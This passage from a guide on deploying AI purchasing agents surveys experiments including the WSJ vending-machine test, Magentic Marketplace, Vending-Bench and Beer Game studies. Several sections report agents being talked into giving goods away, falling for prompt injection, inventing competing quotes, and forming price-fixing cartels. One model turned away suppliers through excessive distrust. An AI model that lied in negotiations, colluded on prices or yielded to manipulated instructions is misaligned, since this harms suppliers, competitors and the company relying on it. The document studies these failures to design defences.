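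One employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the CEO's name. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that a member of staff was the CEO. Better prices and tools had made ordinary trading safer but gave the agents no way to check who had voted or whether a contract was legal.

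### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a later test outside the company, in which Anthropic let Claudius run a machine in the newsroom for three weeks with a starting balance of $1,000. The first version, which used the older Sonnet 3.7, refused requests for a PlayStation 5 and cigarettes while only a few people were in the chat, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined.

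Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the staff returned the PlayStation.

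A journalist had to approve each purchase during this phase, so the PlayStation passed human review. She was taking part in an experiment and had little reason to refuse, so her approval is poor evidence of how a real buyer would behave.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5, added the CEO agent and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 on its own. It held its prices for a while. Long then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the CEO's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told the CEO the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and the CEO demanded confirmation from a named board member. After further discussion, the CEO accepted the minutes, and all prices went back to zero.

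The agents had detected the fraud and chosen the right check, but nothing forced them to wait for the answer. Ordinary software could have kept prices unchanged until a board member confirmed through a separate channel. The $80 limit didn't help because it covered purchases, not the prices Claudius charged. A purchasing agent with a strict spending limit could similarly be talked into waiving a refund or a late-delivery penalty.

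Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as the conversation filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use.

### Magentic Marketplace and the first offer

Microsoft researchers tested manipulation under more controlled conditions in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). They simulated markets for restaurant meals and home improvements, with agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged their agents and paid them. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what each business could supply, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

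In one experiment, some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false credentials, claims of popularity, alarming statements about rivals or prompt injection. None of these changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the most forceful prompt injection. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. The two open models also paid those businesses more when they merely claimed credentials or popularity.

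The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. In purchasing, this bias would reward the roller supplier with the fastest software, and a supplier could exploit it without lying. A simple fix is for the harness to collect quotes until a deadline and shuffle them before showing them to the agent, although this will exclude suppliers whose prices expire within the hour.

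These models date from 2025, and their successors may resist better. But the results ranged from no effect to every payment being affected, so a company should run such tests on the exact model it uses.

### How newer models fare

In Andon Labs' year-long vending simulation, which included dishonest suppliers, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and paid a business that had closed. Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, says the model realised it was in a test and suspected its counterparties were fake. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

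The agent's suspicion was partly correct, since the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers. But it also recalled details of the test from a published paper, so it may be less cautious with real purchases. An agent that distrusts everyone can avoid fraud and still be useless as a buyer, so a company's tests should include honest suppliers with unusually good prices to see whether the agent turns them away.

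More evidence shows that new models deceive suppliers than that they resist deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models lied in negotiations. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

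In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also described a relationship of about three weeks as "months" long. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score, so deception was not necessary to do well.

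Suppliers can run the same models, so a buyer's agent may face a seller that invents competing customers as readily as these agents invented competing quotes. The buying company also has to check its own agent for fabricated quotes, because a supplier who discovers one may refuse to deal with the company again.

### Keeping the reserve price from the agent that talks

Telling an agent to keep its budget secret doesn't work reliably. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers revealed their budgets despite instructions to keep them secret unless disclosure was necessary. In Project Deal, the office marketplace, one agent looking for a bicycle advertised its entire budget of $100, then paid $65 for a broken one. There is no way to know whether keeping the budget secret would have lowered the price, but the seller knew the most the agent could pay.

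For the invented company, a leak that raised prices by 1% on average would cost $120 a deal, a third of the $360 saving. Over 4,000 deals, that comes to $480,000 a year.

The safest design leaves the reserve price out of the talking agent's input altogether. An ordinary program holds the number and tells the agent only what to offer next. Suppose the company would pay at most $12,000 for the rollers:

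1. The program tells the agent to offer $11,000.
2. The supplier asks for $11,900, and the agent passes that figure to the program.
3. The program compares it with the target and rival quotes, and tells the agent to offer $11,300.
4. The supplier accepts, or the program decides whether to raise the offer again.

The agent can't reveal a number it has never received, however persuasive the supplier is. But the supplier can still infer that number from the program's behaviour. If the program accepts anything up to $12,000, a supplier can start at $13,000 and come down by $100 at a time until the program accepts. Limiting the number of rounds makes this harder, as does accepting a price only when it compares well with rival quotes. Neither helps much with the only supplier of a part, which can see from past orders what the company has been willing to pay.

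### Checking claims and identities

The agent should give a supplier's claim no weight until the harness has checked it against another source. If the supplier says steel has risen 8%, software can look up a published price index. If it says rollers are scarce, the company can ask two other suppliers for quotes. The supplier that matched the invented $1.00 soda price could have asked to see the competing quote, but a forged document might have satisfied it. Confirmation therefore has to come from the original source, not from a document sent by the party making the claim.

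Buyers can't check many of a supplier's claims against an independent source. For example, a buyer usually can't verify a supplier's production costs or whether its factory will be full next month. A supplier can also mislead with true facts, such as by citing only the one month in which steel prices rose. The agent can ignore such claims when it sets a price, but it will then sometimes lose goods to a buyer who believed a genuine warning of a shortage.

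As a separate check, the company should verify each supplier's identity once, through a company register and a known contact, and then accept that supplier's quotes only from its authenticated account. Changes to the agent's own instructions should come only through the company's internal systems. Forged board minutes posted in a chat then have no effect, no matter whose signature they carry.

Verifying who sent a message does not show whether the message is honest. Verification also fails when a criminal takes over a real supplier's email account, so the company needs to confirm any change of bank details separately before it pays.

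### Treating supplier text as data

After Project Deal, which took place in a friendly market, Anthropic warned that agents in more competitive markets could face prompt injection and attempts to extract information. A supplier can hide an instruction in many places, such as a product description, a footnote in a quotation or the comments field of an invoice. A person might not notice the text, because the software reads parts of a file that a screen doesn't display.

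The simplest defence is to mark the supplier's text as untrusted and tell the agent not to follow any instructions in it. This helps with some models, but it depends on the model following that warning over the supplier's instructions, which is the behaviour the attack disrupts.

A stronger defence separates reading quotations from negotiating. One model reads the quotation and fills in a form with the item code, price, quantity and delivery date. That model has no tools, so it can't send a message or place an order. Ordinary software then checks that the price is a number, that the item code exists and that the quantity matches the requisition. The negotiating agent receives only the form. An instruction hidden in the original document may confuse the first model, but the form has no field that could carry the instruction to the negotiating agent.

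The hidden text can still make the reading model enter the wrong figure. An openly stated false price or delivery date also passes, because the form accurately records what the supplier wrote. The form also loses anything that doesn't fit its fields. If a supplier offers free installation in return for a later delivery date, a person would need to read the offer, and adding a free-text field for such cases would reintroduce the vulnerability the form is meant to remove.

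### Holding offers that look too good

An unrealistic discount is effective bait because a purchasing agent searches for savings. Suppose a new supplier offers the $12,000 rollers for $7,200, paid in advance. The company saves $4,800 if the offer is genuine, but loses $7,200 if the rollers never arrive.

The earlier rule for human review applies here. If a review costs $60 and catches half of the fraudulent offers, it pays when more than $60 ÷ (0.5 × $7,200), or about 1.7%, of the offers reviewed are fraudulent. The share could easily be higher among unknown sellers who offer 40% off and ask for money in advance. Holding every purchase priced more than 25% below the recent price for review would therefore be inexpensive protection, costing $2,400 a year if it affected 1% of the company's purchases.

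Fraudsters can get past a check for unusually low prices by offering smaller discounts. A fake supplier that offers 8% off passes the check, and so does a real one that makes up for a low price with a three-year renewal. The check also relies on an accurate recent price. If the market fell suddenly, it would hold every honest quote until somebody updated that price.

### High prices without an agreement

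These defences all assume that suppliers compete. If every roller supplier charges too much, rival quotes make the price look normal, and the agent can negotiate well but still overpay because the starting price was inflated.

Suppliers can reach high prices without exchanging a word. Suppose two of them make identical rollers for $500 each, and buyers want 100 a week from whichever is cheaper. If the prices are equal, each supplier sells 50. Both now charge $600. One considers a cut to $590, knowing that its rival will respond the following week and drive both prices down to $510:

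| Supplier's choice | Profit this week | Profit in each later week |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at $600 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cut to $590 | $9,000 | $500 |

Cutting the price earns the supplier an extra $4,000 once, then loses it $4,500 every week after that. If the price war lasts indefinitely, staying at $600 is more profitable as long as the supplier values a dollar of next week's profit at 47 cents or more today. Software that tracks a rival's prices and optimizes for long-run profit can learn this on its own, or may have already learned it from its training text.

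In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether agents running on GPT-4 would collude on prices without being told to. The agents repeatedly set prices for competing products and saw the history of prices, but they couldn't send each other messages. They settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went, and the agents' written plans showed concern about starting a price war.

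Real markets are more varied than two copies of one model selling similar products, and some differences between sellers weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that matched agents held prices about 22% above the competitive level. The margin fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, as did pitting a language model against an older kind of learning algorithm. Combining a larger and a smaller model did not break it up, because one tended to lead on price and the other followed. Silent collusion therefore seems most likely where a few suppliers use similar software and watch the same prices, and less of a concern for buyers in markets with many different suppliers.

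Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. Futurism reports that in the version of the vending simulation where agents run competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games.

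TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, proposing minimum prices and a division of products between sellers. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, so these cartels weren't stable. Andon Labs found that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. This shows that a developer can produce a model that doesn't collude in this test, but Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so reducing one kind of misconduct doesn't guarantee a reduction in another.

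### What a buyer can see and what authorities have said

A buyer can't see its suppliers' costs, software or messages, but some patterns in their quotes are suspicious. Suppliers may raise prices together when no input has become more expensive, or keep them high after the price of steel falls. One supplier may match another's increase within minutes, or a firm that used to bid aggressively may start losing by the same small margin every time. None of these patterns proves collusion, since suppliers that buy the same steel will change their prices together even without colluding.

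The buyer can test for collusion by combining its orders into one sealed competition for 2,000 rollers, which makes a price cut more tempting. In the example above, a supplier that bids $590 against a rival's $600 earns $180,000, compared with $100,000 if both bid $600 and split the order. A price war costing the supplier $4,500 a week would take about 18 weeks to cancel the extra $80,000. If nobody lowers a bid, the buyer has a better reason to look for a new supplier or complain to a competition authority. However, the buyer has to store 2,000 rollers or commit to future deliveries to run this test.

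Competition authorities have said that using software does not excuse price-fixing. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction, and holds the firm liable for illegal pricing even when an algorithm set the prices. The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar position in 2024 in *Price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing*. Price-matching without communication is harder to prosecute, because the Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, and parallel prices alone don't establish one. Messages in which two agents agree on a minimum price would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

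Buyers can collude as well as sellers. A company's purchasing agent could agree with a rival's agent not to bid against it for scarce parts, and competition law also covers cartels of buyers. The company can prevent most such contact by letting its agent message only approved suppliers and blocking competitors' addresses. Some competitors are also suppliers, and a person should handle negotiations with them.

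## Keeping ordering errors from spreading along the supply chain

A mistaken order can do damage even when both sides are honest. The buyer pays for goods it doesn't need, and the error enters the supplier's demand forecast, which is based partly on customers' orders. If the supplier buys more materials as a result, it passes the error on to its own supplier.

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings from retailer to wholesaler to factory. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, reports that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name. They had noticed that shoppers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

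### How one wrong order grows

Suppose a plant uses 20 conveyor rollers a week and orders 20 each week from a distributor. One week its purchasing agent submits the order twice, so the distributor sees demand for 40. The distributor forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks, and it aims to have two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on the way. The mistake then works through its system:

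1. The five-week average rises from 20 to 24.
2. The stock target rises from 40 to 48.
3. The distributor orders 40 rollers to replace those it sold and 8 more to reach the new target.
4. Five weeks later, the mistaken order drops out of the average. The target falls back to 40, and the distributor orders only 12.

The roller manufacturer and the company that makes its steel tube forecast in the same way. Measured in rollers, their orders look like this:

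| Company placing the order | Usual week | When the mistake arrives | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Distributor | 20 | 48 | 12 |
| Roller manufacturer | 20 | 59 | 0 |
| Tube maker | 20 | 75 | 0 |

A duplicate order for 20 rollers has led the tube maker to buy steel for 55 more rollers than usual. Five weeks later it buys no steel, although the plant has used 20 rollers every week. Cancelling the duplicate after two days may not help, because the distributor may already have placed its own larger order.

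Slow deliveries enlarge the swing because a company has to cover more weeks of demand, which multiplies the same forecasting error further. A distributor that aimed for five weeks of stock instead of two would order 60 rollers instead of 48. A more volatile forecast has a similar effect. If the distributor kept its two-week target but averaged only the last two weeks of orders, it would also order 60.

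Chen and colleagues list three other causes, and a purchasing agent could make each one worse. Companies combine small orders into large batches, and an agent might do the same to get a volume discount. Companies also inflate orders when they expect a supplier to ration scarce goods. Finally, they buy early when prices are temporarily low, then order little for weeks.

### How much the swings grow

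The growth has a simple formula when demand varies randomly around a constant average. Let *p* be the number of weeks in the forecast. *L* is the lead time plus one week, as Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, defines it, so *L* = 2 describes goods that take about a week to arrive. If the company targets *L* weeks of forecast demand, its order is:

- order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand *p* weeks earlier

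Variance measures how widely a number swings around its average. The two demands in the equation are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

- variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The two sides are equal for this company, but the ratio is larger if it also adjusts its safety stock after each forecasting error. With *L* = 2 and five weeks of data, the ratio is at least 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12.

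When each company sees only the orders of the one before it, the ratios multiply, so over three stages the variance grows at least 2.12³ times, or about 9.5. If all three companies see customer demand, their values of *L* add up to 6, and the variance at the third stage is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25, or about 6.3 times that of demand. A typical swing in orders, measured by the standard deviation, is then 2.5 times as large as in customer demand instead of 3.1 times. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, the research paper behind these formulas, concludes that sharing demand data reduces the effect without eliminating it.

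Using more data in the forecast makes a larger difference:

| Weeks of data | One stage | Three stages, seeing only orders | Three stages, seeing customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.12 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

But a company that averages 20 weeks of orders will be slow to notice a real change in demand. The formula also assumes that a company can return excess stock for free, though Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference. A language model doesn't order by such a formula, so researchers have to measure its behaviour directly.

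### Agents in the Beer Game

Most of these measurements use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise nearly 70 years old. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order or brew. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. The goal is to keep the costs of leftover stock and unfilled orders low.

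Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, put an AI agent in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates. Their best set-up cost 67% less than the student teams. The researchers later extended the experiment and raised that figure to 80%. Holding a case of beer cost $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer cost $1. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and then 8. Over 20 weeks, the average costs were:

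| Players | Average cost | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | +121% |
| Student teams | $3,207 | |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | −35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with demand data and a budget limit | $1,063 | −67% |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | −77% |
| Small Qwen model, with demand data and a budget limit | $652 | −80% |

The paper's text identifies the Qwen model as Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it isn't certain which model achieved the 80%.

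The student average is also a weak benchmark. It covers 11 teams, and the four worst account for about three-quarters of the total cost. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average. The student average excludes a twelfth team that spent $208,920, which may well have been a mistake or a joke. The students were undergraduates learning the game, so beating them doesn't show that an agent would beat an experienced buyer.

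Long and colleagues also report that in more than 25% of cases, two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed to give the order in the required format. These failures don't show whether the models would exceed a spending limit, but a purchasing system still needs to handle them. Ordinary software should reject an unreadable order rather than guess the quantity.

Small changes to the agents' information or instructions had large effects on costs. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Rewording the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22%. A company that tunes its prompt on one model should therefore expect to repeat the work when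 it changes models.

### Different orders from identical runs

The researchers then ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customers and instructions each time. GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. One part of the problem is that differences between repeated runs of the same AI agents grow along the supply chain and over time, which the researchers named agent bullwhip.

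To measure it, take one company's order in one week and calculate its variance across the 30 runs. Call this *V*(*k*, *t*) for company *k* in week *t*. Agent bullwhip occurs in either of two cases:

- *V*(*k*, *t*) > *V*(*k* − 1, *t*): the runs differ more at a supplier than at its customer in the same week.
- *V*(*k*, *t* + 1) > *V*(*k*, *t*): the runs differ more at the same company a week later.

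The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing orders from week to week within one run, while agent bullwhip is measured by comparing orders for the same week across runs. Agent bullwhip therefore shows whether a company could expect the same result if it started again.

In real life, orders vary both because customers change their minds and because agents do. The researchers separate the two:

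- total variance = variance caused by demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

Decision bullwhip is the increase, as orders move up the supply chain, in the variation that comes from ordering decisions rather than from changes in customer demand. To isolate it, the researchers had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. The retailer's orders still varied a little between runs, and the orders of the companies further up the chain varied much more.

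Such differences can build up quickly in a mathematical model. Suppose each company aims to have two weeks of forecast demand and gives the latest order a 20% weight in its forecast. It then passes on nearly twice the variance it receives, and its own agent adds more. If all four agents add the same amount, the variance between runs is almost 15 times as large for the factory's orders as for the retailer's.

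A common remedy for an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and large differences between runs remained. They attribute this to the models lacking a stable method of ordering. The models overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer already on its way. If a model makes that mistake in most of its answers, voting will select it. Voting also has to remove almost all the variation to work, because whatever remains grows at each later stage.

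### A budget limit compared with further training

Two other remedies worked much better. One capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock.

The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training makes its more successful choices more likely. The model played many games in all four positions. Training compared the cost that followed each order with the cost that followed orders placed from the same position in the same week of other games. The model practised on randomly varying demand, so the test, in which demand jumped from 4 cases to 8, was new to it.

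| Agents, 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with the budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget limit made the results about as consistent as training did, though training lowered average costs further. Using both added little. In the 20-week game, the limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the small Qwen model.

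When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the agents did worse than with no training. Training succeeded when one model learned from the experience of all four positions. A company usually can't train its suppliers' agents or see their costs, so a limit is the realistic choice for most buyers.

The limit was easier to set in the game than it would be in a company, because the researchers knew total customer demand in advance, while a company has to estimate it. A limit based on last year's demand could leave the company short of goods if demand rises.

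### Rare losses and real supply chains

These averages can hide rare large losses, and 30 runs are too few to find them. Even if none of the 30 runs had such a loss, the 3/*n* rule would imply only that the true rate is probably below about 10%.

Researchers can use the Beer Game to test how an ordering error spreads and whether a control reduces it, because they can hold everything else constant. The game does not reliably show how large the effect would be in a real business. It has one product and one supplier at each stage, and players cannot cancel an order, negotiate or call to check a quantity. Managers in real companies can also foresee nearly a third of the signals behind the bullwhip effect about nine months ahead. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of the game, which might make their results look better than they should.

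### Where other experiments agree and disagree

Independent experiments also found the bullwhip effect among AI agents. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the Beer Game 32 times for each set-up, using DeepSeek and GPT models. Weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8. When all four agents were equally strong, order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain.

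When Long's team compared the agents with people, the median order variance was 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for two groups of human players. The averages differed far more, at 29 to 58 for the agents and 1,148 and 8,434 for the human groups, because a few human teams placed enormous orders. People had the more extreme failures in this experiment, so the agents' wild runs don't show that human buyers are safer.

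The two teams disagree about sharing stock data. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing it cut the agents' average order variance by 31% to 56%. Long and colleagues found that it offered little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The studies used different models and demand patterns, and either difference could explain the disagreement. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that when people placed the orders, sharing stock data reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

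Using a stronger model in one position could make the whole chain perform worse. When Jiang and colleagues upgraded only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that agent's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. They think the stronger agent reacted more forcefully to misleading orders while still giving too little weight to goods on the way. Upgrading only the retailer, which sees real demand, helped somewhat. A company could therefore upgrade its agent and see its costs fall without realising it had raised its suppliers' costs, and those suppliers may eventually charge it higher prices.

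Jiang and colleagues also tested an ordinary program that based its stock target on recent demand, and they found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Some effect may still have been present, since the formula for moving averages predicts it. Even so, the result suggests that a simple rule can be steadier than a language model.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, made that comparison in much more detail, though for a single company and not a chain. They wrote 1,320 stock-ordering problems and scored each method by its profit as a share of an ideal maximum. The ordinary rule raised stock to a calculated target and capped the size of each order. The results for Gemini 3 Flash were:

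| Who decides the order | All problems | Stable demand | Some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Language model that sees the rule's advice | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.385 |

The rule did best when demand was stable, because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend. The rule did badly when a quarter of all orders got lost, because it counted the lost goods as still on the way. The model on its own also overstocked regardless of holding costs, with goods left over in 74% of periods when those costs were high and 76% when they were low.

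Human review helped in this setting. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who saw the model's advice and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.464 for people who gave the model general guidance every four periods. The result is more encouraging than the earlier evidence on reviewers who approve an agent's work, perhaps because these participants had to enter a quantity themselves instead of clicking "approve".

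### Mistakes passed between a company's own agents

A mistake can grow inside one company before it reaches a supplier. Suppose one agent reports stock, a second decides how much to order and a third negotiates. The warehouse record lists "4", meaning four boxes of ten rollers, but the first agent reports four rollers. The second has a target of 60 in stock, so it requests 56 instead of 20. The third gets a volume discount and reports a saving, which makes the mistake look like a success. The order passes every check because it matches the request and its cost, about $33,600, is below the $50,000 limit.

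A stale stock figure causes a different error, the duplicate order. If the warehouse updates its records overnight, an agent that orders 20 rollers in the morning may see the same low stock in the afternoon and order 20 more. The agents in the Beer Game made a similar mistake when they ignored goods that were already on the way.

An agent can also invent a fact about a supplier. One agent might write in a summary that the roller factory closes in August, and the next agent might order two months' supply of rollers to prepare. The second agent can't tell the closure is invented because the summary gives no source.

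These three cases are illustrations, and it is uncertain how often they happen in purchasing, but there is better evidence for the general mechanism. Reid and colleagues note that in long tasks where nobody can quickly verify a plan, early errors compound over every later step. As a rough guide, if five agents in a row each introduce an error 1% of the time and never correct each other, about 4.9% of orders will contain at least one error. For the invented company, that would be about 196 orders a year.

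### The same mistake at many companies

When many customers make unrelated mistakes, a supplier barely notices, because some order too much while others order too little. That protection weakens if the customers' agents run on the same model. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, and each one's weekly order is typically off by 10 units:

| How similar the customers' errors are | Typical error in the supplier's total orders |
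|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 units |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 554 units |
| Identical | 1,000 units |

The comparison of more than 350 models showed that language models tend to share mistakes. The idea that this would make many companies misorder at once is conjecture, since they have different stock, contracts and instructions. The most plausible trigger is a public event that all the agents interpret in the same way. If a news story suggests a shortage of bearings, thousands of agents might increase their orders within an hour and create the shortage themselves. People also panic-buy, but more slowly, which gives suppliers some time to respond.

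No single buyer can keep ordering errors from spreading. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Using a mixture of models might help, but in Jiang's experiment, mixing strong and weak agents sometimes made the chain less stable. A supplier is better placed than a buyer to notice a spreading error, since it can see many customers raise their orders on the same day and ask them why before it expands production.

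### Setting limits on order size

The simplest control is to set a range for each item and have ordinary software hold any order outside it. The range has to apply to the week's total, because the plant's duplicate consisted of two orders for 20 rollers, and each would have looked normal by itself. It should also count units, not dollars, because a falling price could hide a growing quantity. Reserving budget during negotiations limits how much money the agent can commit, but it doesn't show that the company is buying too many rollers.

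Past orders are the best basis for the range. If weekly orders for an item average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the choice might look like this:

| Range | Share of ordinary orders held | Holds in 4,000 orders | Cost at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 4.6% | about 182 | $10,900 |
| 5 to 35 | 0.3% | about 11 | $650 |

Both ranges would catch the 40 rollers. The percentages assume that orders follow a bell curve, but real orders usually include more extreme quantities, so the company should test the range on last year's orders before using it. Human review breaks even only if at least 1.4% of held orders are wrong, so if reviewers find fewer than three mistakes in 200 held orders, the range is too narrow and the company should widen it.

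A second limit should cap the total in stock and on order, since an agent can stay within its weekly range and still overbuy for months. Four weeks of expected use might be a reasonable starting cap for rollers that take a week to arrive. Someone should revise both limits when demand really changes.

Very tight limits can be expensive. Chen and Samroengraja (2004) compared two ordering policies in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* and found that the one with much steadier orders often had higher total costs. The aim should be to stop mistakes while still letting orders vary sensibly with demand.

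### Checking data and sharing it

Inside the company, every figure that one agent passes to another should carry its unit, date and source. Ordinary software can then convert boxes to rollers, refuse a stock figure that is older than the latest order, and hold an order that relies on supplier information without a source. The software should also recalculate the order from the original records, because a second agent checking the first agent's summary would repeat any mistake in it.

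A buyer can send its supplier the number of rollers it uses each week. In the earlier example, the distributor would see that the plant still used 20 and that the extra order was probably a mistake or a change in stock. The buyer should also label corrections, so that the supplier can remove a cancelled order from its forecast. Current use is a safer figure to share first than stock levels, because experiments on stock data have had conflicting results and a supplier that knows its customer's stock is nearly gone can hold out for a higher price.

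The supplier can also ask the customer to confirm any order that reaches, say, 1.5 times their usual quantity. It should wait for the answer before ordering materials. This delays genuine large orders by a few hours, which is a reason to exempt emergencies that a person has already confirmed by phone.

### Stopping the agent and falling back on a rule

One held order is usually an isolated problem, but several on the same day suggest a shared cause, such as a faulty price file or a model update. If the limits hold 1% of the invented company's roughly 16 orders a day, three or more holds in one day would happen by chance only about once in six or seven years. Three holds in a day are therefore a good trigger for stopping the agent automatically. Two would happen by chance about three days a year, which is too often. The stop should block new orders in the ordering system, and somebody then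 has to check the orders the agent has already sent. Stopping payments requires separate controls.

Simply ceasing to order would create another false signal. If the plant orders nothing for a week and 40 rollers the week after, its distributor will first see demand collapse and then double. The company therefore needs a fallback rule that keeps ordinary orders going:

- order = target − stock on hand − goods on order + goods owed to customers

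If the target is 60 rollers, with 25 in stock and 15 on the way, the rule orders 20. If the target stays fixed, each order replaces what the plant has used, and Chen and colleagues point out that this produces no bullwhip effect. Somebody should still review the target every month or so, or the plant will run short when demand grows.

The rule's main weakness, seen in Baek's experiment, is that it counts a lost delivery as goods on order indefinitely. An alert when a delivery is a week late lets a person find out what happened and remove the missing goods from the calculation.

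The company can also use the rule every day and let the agent adjust the rule's recommendation within the permitted range. In Baek's experiment, this kind of combination did better overall than the rule or the model alone. Before choosing an arrangement, the company should test each one on its own past demand, including weeks with late and lost deliveries. *AIM-Bench* (2025) offers five simulated supply chains with uncertain demand, delivery times and partner behaviour, which could provide further test cases. The rule may well be enough for items with steady demand, such as rollers, so the company could use the agent only for items whose demand is changing.

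## Controlling payments and transfers of cash

A company often has time to correct an ordering mistake. If the invented company accidentally orders $12,000 of stock rollers, it can cancel before they ship or return them for a $1,800 fee. If it sends $12,000 to the wrong bank account, the recipient can move the money within minutes and the company may never get it back. Card payments are easier to dispute than bank transfers, and there is usually no bank that can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Payments therefore need their own controls, even when the agent had authority to make the deal.

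### How software moves money after a deal

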